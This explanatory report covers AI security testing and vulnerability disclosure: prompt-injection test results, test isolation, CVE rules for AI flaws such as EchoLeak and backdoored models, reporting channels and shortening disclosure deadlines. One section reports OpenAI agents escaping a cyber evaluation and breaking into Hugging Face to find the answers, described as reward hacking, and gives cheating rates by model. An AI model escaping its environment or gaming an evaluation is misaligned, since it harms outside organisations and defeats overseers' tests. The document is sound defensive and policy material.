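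The results also depend on what the model is doing, so a company whose assistant clicks through websites would learn very little from tests in a restricted programming environment. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attacks succeeded in such an environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

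Developers also choose different attacks. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, for its GPT-5.5 report. A score against known attacks can't be compared with a result from testers who could invent new ones. Even two results from what seems to be the same test may not be comparable, because benchmarks change. Gray Swan was using version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark by December.

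Buyers can therefore rank models only by results from a single test run the same way on each model. For any other result, a buyer should ask the supplier how many attempts each attacker had, whether attackers could adapt their methods, which safeguards were on, and whether the test resembled the buyer's own use. If the supplier can't answer, the buyer is better off running a small test of its own.

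### When a test reaches a real organisation

Tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during cyber evaluations. In July, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to the evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). METR, a research organisation that investigated the case, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

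Either way, the agents were pursuing a good result with no outside criminal involved, and the evaluation had given them a reason to look beyond it. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. Cheating rates vary widely between models. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even at the lower rate, a tester would see about eight cheating runs in every thousand.

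Isolating tests from real systems is therefore the most important precaution. A test environment should contain copies of the systems under attack, with invented data and no working passwords for anything real. This can conflict with the advice to test the production configuration, but the company can keep the same model, prompts and permissions while replacing the documents, mailboxes and recipients. For example, if the testers want to try an email that spreads to everyone in the contact list, the list should contain only addresses they control.

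Testers also need a list of authorised targets, and the network should enforce it. Zero model trust applies here too, so telling the agents which machines to attack isn't enough. Permission from the company that ordered the test doesn't extend to anyone else's systems. If an agent finds a route to an outside server, the testers should stop the agent, even if the route would lead to a more interesting result.

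Someone should monitor the test while it runs and have the authority to end it. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in happened on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Testers should learn that a test has gone wrong before the victim tells them, so an alert should go off at the first contact with any address not on the list of permitted addresses. Logs should be stored where the agents can't change them.

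If a test reaches a real organisation, the testers should notify it immediately, even before they can fully explain what happened. The organisation needs to know when the contact happened, which accounts and data were involved, and whether the agents left anything behind. Otherwise its staff may spend days looking for a criminal. The testers should preserve their logs for the investigation and agree with the organisation on how to dispose of any data the agents copied.

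### Whether outside testing should be mandatory

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes. Developers know their models best, but they have products to sell and decide which results to emphasise. Legally required outside tests could give buyers comparable figures. Such tests would be especially useful for models whose weights anyone can download, because a small company that hosts one may have no supplier to ask for help. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that published comparisons will make developers compete on safety.

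A test by an outside firm can still be easy to pass. An outside firm produced the 0.00% figure for Claude Code, and if developers choose and pay their testers, firms that find fewer problems may get more work. Complete independence is difficult in such a small field. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but developers have sponsored its competitions, and it has created benchmarks with Nvidia.

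Mandatory testing could also become a formality. If a law prescribed a fixed set of attacks, developers would train their models to resist those attacks, and the test would soon stop distinguishing good defences from bad ones. A model update can make earlier results out of date. Good testers are probably scarce, since the work requires knowledge of both machine learning and ordinary hacking. Giving more outsiders access to unreleased models also increases the risk of leaks and accidents.

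These objections apply more to badly designed requirements than to outside testing in general. Requiring outside testing seems justified for suppliers of widely used models that can take actions with serious consequences, but excessive for a travel agency's chatbot. Testers should be free to choose their attacks, and should have to publish the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the areas they didn't cover. Someone other than the developer should choose the testers, even if the developer pays for them.

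Bug bounties, which pay people for each flaw they find, avoid part of the incentive problem because participants earn nothing for reporting that they found no flaws. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against deployed agents. A bounty can't guarantee that anyone will examine the less exciting parts of a system, so it would work best alongside a planned test.

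## Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities

Testers sometimes find flaws in products that many organisations use. To warn other users, the finder or the supplier can request a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711, to have the flaw added to the public list of vulnerabilities. The CVE Program issues identifiers only for vulnerabilities, and security specialists disagree about which AI model failures qualify.

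### How a flaw gets an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, contains the current criteria. It took effect on 25 August 2026 and binds CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. OpenAI is one, and Anthropic became the 282nd CNA in the United States on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan, in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

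The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. An identifier normally comes about as follows:

1. The finder contacts the CNA whose scope best fits the product, usually the supplier. This CNA has the first opportunity to assign an identifier.
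2. The CNA decides whether the evidence shows a vulnerability, and whether there is more than one. Flaws that engineers could fix independently should get separate identifiers.
3. The CNA assigns the identifier and gives it to the finder.
4. After making the identifier public, the CNA has 72 hours to publish the CVE record. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw and link to a public source. It must also give the flaw's type or cause, unless the CNA can't yet determine it.

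A supplier alone can't keep a publicly known vulnerability off the list. If the supplier refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.

The rules mention AI only once, where they forbid CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology. A CNA therefore can't reject a report merely because it concerns a language model. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one if they can't clearly decide.

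Another rule excludes many attacks on AI. Under this rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the detector is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Filters for prompt injection are inherently imperfect, so a reworded attack that merely gets past one doesn't count.

CNAs also shouldn't assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. The email assistant in the running example is such a product, because the company built it for its own staff. A tester who makes it leak a contract has found a serious flaw, but the flaw probably won't appear in the CVE list unless its cause is in a public product, such as a library the company downloaded.

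### What depends on the identifier

Keller explains in *No CVE, no problem* that CVE identifiers let defenders match notices, scanner results and patches from different suppliers. A vulnerability scanner typically compares the software on a company's machines with lists of affected versions, so it may miss a flaw that has no record. Suppliers that are CNAs must cite the identifiers in their public notices.

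Some patch deadlines depend on identifiers too. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue, called KEV, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, listed by CVE number. In the summer of 2026 it added CVE-2026-45659, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A flaw without an identifier can be just as dangerous without triggering such a deadline.

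Keller, who works for the security company Zafran, adds that researchers may describe the same AI flaw in different ways, which makes it hard for security teams to recognise duplicates. He recommends that companies keep an internal register of AI flaws that have no identifiers. But every published record creates work for the teams that have to check it, and that work is wasted if they can't do anything about the flaw.

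### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

The chip and software company NVIDIA makes this objection in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that identifiers should be assigned to the applications that use a model and to the frameworks (software libraries) that load and run it. NVIDIA considers a model's tendency to memorise data or misread altered pictures a statistical property that application designers have to allow for.

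NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts secrets from a database one bit at a time. The database answers every query as designed, and the fault is in the application that let the attacker send those queries. Similarly, a model that misreads an altered stop sign is applying what it learned, and the application using the model should have limited or checked the input.

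NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get an identifier:

1. Has the model failed to perform its intended function, and does that failure breach security?
2. Does the problem affect only this particular model, so that people could use an identifier to find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks a flaw in an AI model should almost never count as a vulnerability or get its own identifier. If malicious instructions can manipulate every language model, giving each model an identifier for this would only repeat a general warning. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning the training data. The compromised file is a specific object that people can track, although NVIDIA thinks checking where models come from is often a better remedy.

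The answer to the first question depends on how one describes the model's function. A model that obeys a malicious email has failed if it is supposed to follow its owner's instructions, but not if it only has to predict the next word. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition also leaves out behaviours that violate an implicit policy, a category that fits learned behaviour quite well. NVIDIA describes CVEs as a way to track fixable weaknesses, whereas the current rules recommend an identifier even when no fix exists.

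Another CVE rule supports NVIDIA's conclusion. It applies when a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product. If the other product can be used securely, each insecure implementation must get its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. CaMeL, the design that separates planning from untrusted text, suggests that an application can often use a language model without letting a stranger's email determine its actions. Assigning the identifier to the application therefore seems right for most prompt injection.

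### The case for tracking flaws in models

The best argument for model-level records is that users need to know which version of a model fails, and how. Suppose a supplier's new model, unlike the previous one, ignores the labels that mark an email as untrusted whenever the email contains a certain phrase. Customers could return to the old version or block the phrase, but only if someone tells them about the flaw. Records for individual applications wouldn't be enough, because many affected applications would be internal ones that can't get an identifier.

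Models also differ in how often attackers manage to manipulate them, as the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection showed. But a CVE record normally lists a version as affected or unaffected, which is a poor fit for a success rate that changes with the attacker's skill and the surrounding safeguards. Published test results are a better way to report these rates.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes an "AI-CVE" identifier, with a minimum set of details for each record. Its sample record describes an attack in which an attacker trains "shadow models" to imitate the target and uses them to extract confidential information. The attacker must be able to query the target repeatedly, see its full prediction vectors, which give a score for every possible answer, and have some access to similar training data.

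This example partly supports NVIDIA's position, because a service could hide the full scores without changing the model, but users would still benefit from knowing which services reveal them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours integrating AI vulnerability standards into frameworks such as the CVE Program, although the company has a commercial interest because it sells security products.

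A reasonable compromise would be to give a flaw in a model version its own identifier if a specific input reliably triggers it, other versions don't share it, and users can do something about it. This would cover many backdoors and the hypothetical phrase above, but not the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in malicious text.

### The working group's draft guidance

The CVE Program has been trying to settle this question since August 2024, when Keller says it formed an AI working group. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January show that the group was drafting guidance for CNAs, to be used once the board agreed on it. The group published a blog post in February 2025 and then began a playbook for deciding which AI flaws should get identifiers.

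The board discussed a draft of the playbook on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, its main subjects were prompt injection and bugs in model deserialization, in which software turns a stored file back into a working model. With some file formats, an attacker can hide code that runs during this step. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

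Keller reports an early conclusion that CNAs should distinguish prompt injection attacks that merely get past a detector from those that expose personal data or reveal hidden functions. Only attacks with such security effects could qualify for an identifier. The distinction is useful because it depends on what the attacker achieves rather than how the malicious text is worded.

The board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. A final version may exist, but none seems to be publicly available. Version 4.2.0 of the CNA rules, approved more than ten months after the board discussed the draft, clarifies the rule on getting past detectors but doesn't mention prompt injection. CNAs still have to apply general rules to AI flaws, so two CNAs could reasonably reach different decisions about the same flaw.

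### CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection

A CVE record describes one vulnerability in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of error. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, part of CWE version 4.20 from April 2026, contains four entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't detect or handle adversarial changes to its input |
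| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't properly validate what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that lets the data pass for instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A product uses insecure settings when it runs a model |

MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack, so CWE-1427 has to describe the error that lets it succeed. The error is that the product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

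CWE-1427 is narrower than its subject suggests. According to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, a different entry may be needed for jailbreaks or for prompts that include untrusted third-party text, as in indirect prompt injection. Before choosing CWE-1427 for a report about a malicious email, a CNA therefore has to determine whether the product built the prompt badly or shouldn't have trusted the email at all.

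CIRCL counts 29 CVE records that refer to CWE-1427. One of them, CVE-2026-123653, concerns the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix and lists the faulty function, the affected versions and the patched version. It also cites CWE-349, the weakness of accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. The record looks much like one for ordinary software, which suggests that developers can fix some prompt injection flaws at a specific place in the code.

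Another, CVE-2026-126767, covers a chat assistant in OpsTree's REMS software that reveals its system prompt to signed-in users. The record lists no fixed version and may help an administrator decide whether to turn the assistant off, but a leaked system prompt is much less serious than a leaked contract.

### Four cases

**A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.** Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions that its supplier has banned. The text may be dangerous, but the user hasn't gained access to anyone's data, changed a system or interrupted a service. Under the CNA rules, behaviour without a security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) likewise excludes jailbreaks from its CVE assignment policy and directs people to separate channels for safety problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found no channel of any kind at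 36% of 264 AI vendors. The same jailbreak could count as a vulnerability if it made an agent open files that the user had no right to see.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might later retrieve while answering an unrelated question. Copilot could then leak internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw counts as a vulnerability because it allowed a breach of confidentiality in a specific public product. It would not have counted if the email had only got past a filter.

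Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE identifier even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI might not have assigned one to a similar flaw, because its policy generally excludes server-side issues. The CNA rules allow both approaches. They recommend an identifier for flaws that could cause significant harm or that require action from others, and they provide a tag for products available only as hosted services. Microsoft's approach seems better for serious leaks, because customers may need to check whether an attacker took their data before the fix.

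GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss tasks and bugs in entries called issues. CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The flaw easily meets the criteria because it harmed confidentiality and its record lists the product and affected versions. It falls under CWE-1427. GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so administrators can tell from their version number whether to update. These fixes also suggest that GitLab could solve the problem in the software around the model.

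**A poisoned model on a public repository.** Here the answer depends on what the attacker did:

- If the attacker uploads a file that runs ordinary malware when someone opens it, the malware must not get an identifier, because the CNA rules exclude general-purpose malicious code. A framework that runs such code when it should only load a model may have a vulnerability of its own.
- If the attacker takes a legitimate model and adds a backdoor, a CNA may treat the altered product as a vulnerability. NVIDIA's exception could also apply, provided the backdoor is reproducible.
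- If the attacker trains a new model with a backdoor and publishes it under a new name, the rules give no clear answer. Nobody has modified an existing product, and it is debatable whether weights count as code.

An identifier would be useful in either backdoor case. Deleting the model from the repository doesn't remove copies that companies have already downloaded, but a record with the file's cryptographic hash would help them find those copies. Some scanner suppliers already use their own identifiers. Mend's *Risks in AI models* describes a separate series for malicious packages, which usually have no direct connection to CVEs. This works for Mend's customers, but users of another scanner may see a different identifier for the same file.

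### How many AI flaws the public lists contain

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. He built a system of AI agents to sort the records into three categories, with one component proposing an answer and another criticising it (an actor-critic pattern). The system then matched the adversarial AI records to the attack classes in NIST's taxonomy.

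| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records concern ordinary flaws in the software used to build or run AI. Maugeri found more disclosures with adversarial implications from 2024 onwards, but some attack classes in the NIST taxonomy were still underrepresented.

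The small share of adversarial records doesn't show that adversarial flaws are rare. CNAs leave out most jailbreaks by design, some suppliers rarely assign identifiers to flaws in hosted services, and internal applications don't appear at all. The classification may also contain errors, because AI agents made it from records that are often short. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of suppliers' notices and using more advanced language models.

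The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a much wider range of flaws. Its taxonomy covers security, ethics and performance, and sorts flaws by six stages of a model's development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. One AVID report describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model's classification of a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changed with the country named. Users of the model should know about this flaw, but it has no security impact and so wouldn't qualify for a CVE identifier.

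AVID's coverage is too small for a company to rely on. Besides the 40 vulnerability entries, Krawczyk and colleagues counted only ten reports of concrete cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. They also found that the database focuses on flaws from the development phase and doesn't currently cover the operation of AI systems. A company could use AVID's categories to organise its own register of flaws, but the absence of results for a particular model is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

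## How AI vulnerabilities are reported and disclosed

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to deal with a new flaw. The finder tells the supplier privately, and the supplier gets time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. Security specialists developed this procedure for ordinary software over three decades. It works less well for flaws in models, and AI tools now find bugs in ordinary software faster than many projects can fix them.

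### From a private report to a public notice

Two international standards cover the supplier's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, mainly how to receive reports and publish advisories (public notices about a flaw and its remedy). ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of investigating a report and developing a fix.

Suppose a tester finds that the open-source library the company's assistant uses to open PDF attachments will run an attacker's code when it reads a certain file. Disclosure would normally go as follows:

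1. The tester looks for the project's security contact, often in a file called security.txt on its website, and privately sends the malicious PDF, the affected version and the steps to reproduce the problem. The report should also state when the tester intends to publish.
2. The maintainers, who look after the library, acknowledge the report. If nobody replies, the tester can ask a coordinator to help, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
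3. The maintainers validate the report by reproducing the bug. They also work out which versions it affects, how serious it is and whether other products contain the same code.
4. They write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and agree on a release date with the tester.
5. They release the fix and publish an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier. The tester can publish the technical details at the same time or wait until users have updated.

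The disclosure window is the time the finder gives the supplier to fix a bug before publishing it. Without one, a supplier could leave a bug unfixed for years while attackers found it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious bugs in widely used products, adopted deadlines because it was concerned that patches took too long. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 bugs reported since February 2015. Suppliers had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, so only 60 became public without a patch. The deadlines may not have caused all of these fixes, but suppliers could meet them in most cases.

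### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Suppose a tester finds that an invoice can make an AI assistant send a contract to a stranger. The tester reports this to the supplier of the assistant's model, which has to reproduce the attack. If the attack works in 6% of attempts and the supplier tries it ten times, there is about a 54% chance that every attempt fails. The supplier might then close a valid report.

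*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Suppliers can also change a hosted model without customers noticing, so the tester may be unable to repeat the attack on the old version. A vulnerability report should therefore include the date, the model's exact version, and the number of attempts and successes.

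The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the hacking conference DEF CON 32, gave participants a description of the model's purpose and limits, asked for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes. A supplier could adopt part of this procedure by announcing in advance how many successes, in how many attempts, it would accept as proof of a vulnerability.

Disclosure is also difficult because one attack may work on many suppliers' models. When the maintainers of a PDF library fix a bug, every product that uses the library can adopt the same fix. But each model supplier has to retrain its own model or adjust its own filters, and whoever finds the attack has to contact all of them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Telling more suppliers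 increases the risk of a leak, but the customers of any supplier who isn't told remain exposed.

According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of AI vendors, Boucher and colleagues received little response when they reported that an imperceptible change to a text's encoding could mislead several companies' language models. Most of the companies did not introduce fixes at the time.

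Publishing a vulnerability is riskier when no patch exists. For example, once the text of a malicious invoice that fools an AI product is public, anyone can copy it, and the supplier may have no reliable way to block the attack. But keeping the text secret indefinitely would leave customers trusting a product that attackers may already know how to fool.

The closest precedent for a flaw in a model is probably a flaw in computer hardware, which a supplier often can't repair with a simple update. Project Zero gave suppliers extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors, and still allows rare exceptions for hardware. Someone who finds a flaw in a model could publish the affected products, the possible damage, the attack's success rate and any mitigations at the deadline, but hold back the exact wording of the attack a little longer. A skilled attacker might work out the wording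 anyway, but a company using an affected product would know enough to stop its assistant from emailing strangers.

### Which AI companies accept reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by University of Edinburgh researchers, examines how AI companies handle vulnerability reports. The researchers took 264 vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner and searched for disclosure policies in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the vendors' own websites. They found 168 documents, which they sorted by what each covered. They also compared archived versions and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

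The researchers found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, for 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have the same trouble. The share without a channel was 8% among companies that provide models and 68% among platforms for data science and machine learning.

The researchers divided the vendors into three groups:

| Group | Vendors | Share | How they treat reports about AI |
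|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | State which AI flaws they accept, or offer a separate channel |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accept reports, but have not updated their policies for AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Have no channel at all (96) or refuse reports about AI (7) |

Only seven vendors refused AI reports, so the name "restrictive" makes the last group sound more hostile than it is. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept such reports. For example, the maker of the programming tool Cursor had a policy that didn't mention AI, but it still fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

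The study's percentages for particular flaws are shares of the policy statements that mentioned each flaw, not of all 264 vendors. Prompt injection was "in scope" in 10 of 14 statements (71%), so at most 10 vendors, or about 4%, expressly accepted reports of it. Adversarial examples were in scope in 4 of 5 statements (80%), model extraction in 9 of 10 (90%), and jailbreaks in 3 of 11. For hallucinations, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but its own count of 1 in 7 comes to 14%.

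Vendors were much more consistent about flaws defined by their effect on security, such as unauthorised access to data, which they accepted in 29 of 32 statements. The tester with the invoice would therefore do better to report that a stranger can obtain a confidential contract than to report "a prompt injection". Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the finder couldn't demonstrate enough impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected and five because the results weren't reproducible.

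The tester may also not know which company to contact, since a product's supplier often rents its model from another company. The Edinburgh researchers recommend that application vendors either forward reports of model flaws to the model's provider or say whose model they use and where to report its flaws.

### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, so that someone who finds a flaw can write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems from developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but no separate field for its version or for how the finder accessed the model, such as through a website or another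 company's product. Developers said they needed these details to fix a flaw.

FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the invoice, which has only worked in a test, the answers are no, yes and no. The form then leaves out questions that don't apply. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The finder identifies the affected system and classifies the flaw with categories based on OWASP's lists of AI risks. Other categories cover the harm to people, the effect on the system and the attacker's tactics.

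The result is a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and send it personally, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI then sends the report through their official email addresses or automated connections. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer and other relevant organisations to the list. The tester with the invoice could reach the model's supplier and CERT/CC with one submission.

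Sending a report to many organisations before a fix exists gives attackers more places to steal it from. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by letting the finder choose who receives a report and by not storing reports centrally. The finder might first send the report to the affected supplier and a coordinator, and later to public databases.

The evidence for FLARE-AI is still limited. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, and their comments led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for some questions. This suggests the form is usable, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether people report more flaws with it or whether developers fix them sooner. An easier form could also bring recipients more poor reports.

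### Legal protection and rewards

Someone who tests a product without permission may break the law even with good intentions. Many suppliers therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Among the policies that didn't mention AI, most of those with a section on legal compliance named no particular law and told researchers only to obey all applicable laws, which is little help to someone unsure whether a test is legal.

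A supplier can promise safe harbour only on its own behalf. If a test file, such as a malicious invoice, reaches another company's server, that company can still object. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems owned or operated by third parties, even if they have an Anthropic web address. US copyright law has only limited exemptions for research on protected systems.

Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves model output containing it as evidence may commit an offence. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and directs reporters to the appropriate authorities.

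Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty. The Edinburgh researchers found public reward information for AI flaws in 33 programmes. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No programme's top reward was higher for AI flaws than for other vulnerabilities.

The main developers' reporting terms differ considerably. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to its public bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). It requires a working proof of concept for bounty reports and may close theoretical reports written by AI. This is a reasonable way to discourage a large volume of speculative reports, but a researcher whose attack works only occasionally would need to send records of many attempts.

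Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its AI bounty, according to Longpre and colleagues, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can remain anonymous. Other researchers and their AI agents will be able to learn from these reports.

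The Edinburgh researchers give some of other developers' terms as of 2025, which may have changed since. OpenAI excluded model problems from its bounty, saying they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and offered a separate channel without rewards. Microsoft had its own severity table for AI flaws, which described one type, adversarial perturbation, as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Meta excluded some problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently. Terms like these favour flaws that resemble ordinary bugs, so researchers who want to be paid have less reason to look for attacks that work one time in 20.

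### Why disclosure windows are shrinking

A long disclosure window is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the bug in the meantime. This used to be a fair assumption for many bugs, because finding them took rare skill and weeks of work. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter windows because language models have made that assumption much less reliable.

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives Project Zero's three reasons for this policy. Attackers can find and exploit bugs faster with language models, and several people are more likely to find the same bug while it is still secret. Attackers can also turn a patch into a working attack much sooner. A patch reveals where the bug was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Project Zero now assumes that attacks start as soon as a patch appears,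 which it calls a reasonable but imperfect model.

The third reason is the number of vulnerabilities. Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with each supplier over whether a bug is fixed or deserves an extension.

Anthropic also reports that different people are finding the same bugs more often, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Google's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. These duplicates come only from people who report bugs, so they don't measure how often criminals find the same ones, but criminals have access to similar tools. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Google's threat researchers described an exposed server containing an attacker's system for finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them.

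AI tools may also leak undisclosed bugs more directly. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) raised the concern that maintainers use public AI services to write fixes and advisories for such bugs. If a service trains on those conversations, it might help another user find the same bug. The writer gave no example of this happening, but asked whether shorter periods of secrecy would reduce the risk.

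These bugs matter for AI systems because they run on ordinary software. Anthropic has used its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in software including the Linux operating system, the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the office program LibreOffice. The company's assistant could easily depend on all four, for example if it uses LibreOffice to read attachments.

### The new deadlines

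Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes the team's old rule, under which it gave suppliers 90 days to release a patch and then waited 30 days before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. If a supplier patched a bug on day 47, the team published the details on day 77.

Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes each bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The exceptions are bugs that attackers are already using, details that others have published, and cases where the supplier asks Project Zero to publish.

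Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new terms for bugs the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity bugs after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It will normally publish full technical details 30 days after the patch. For bugs under active attack, the target is seven days.

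The table shows when full details would normally become public, counting from the day of the report:

| Policy | If there is no patch | If a patch appears on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, critical and high severity, from January 2027 | Day 30 | Day 50 |
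| Anthropic, other bugs, from January 2027 | Day 45 | Day 50 |

For now, Project Zero's change gives users more time to update when a supplier releases a patch quickly. From 2028, it could leave them only one day before the details are published if the supplier releases a patch on day 29. Project Zero argues that the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy, because the patch had already revealed the bug. This is a strong argument about skilled attackers, but published details still help less skilled ones. Anthropic's delay seems better for software that each customer has to update by hand, but Project Zero's fixed date is easier to enforce.

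The two also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines, reasoning that attackers are no more likely to notice a serious bug than a minor one. That may be true, but maintainers with more bugs than they can fix still need to fix the worst ones first, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage them to do so.

Anthropic's disclosure policy allows it to give a maintainer 14 extra days if a fix is under way. Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator if nobody replies within 15 days. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, criticised the previous version of the policy for promising to share details once a patch was out while also waiting 45 days before publishing full technical details. The new version keeps both promises but shortens the wait. The two are compatible if the first notice is only a summary, but Anthropic could make this clearer.

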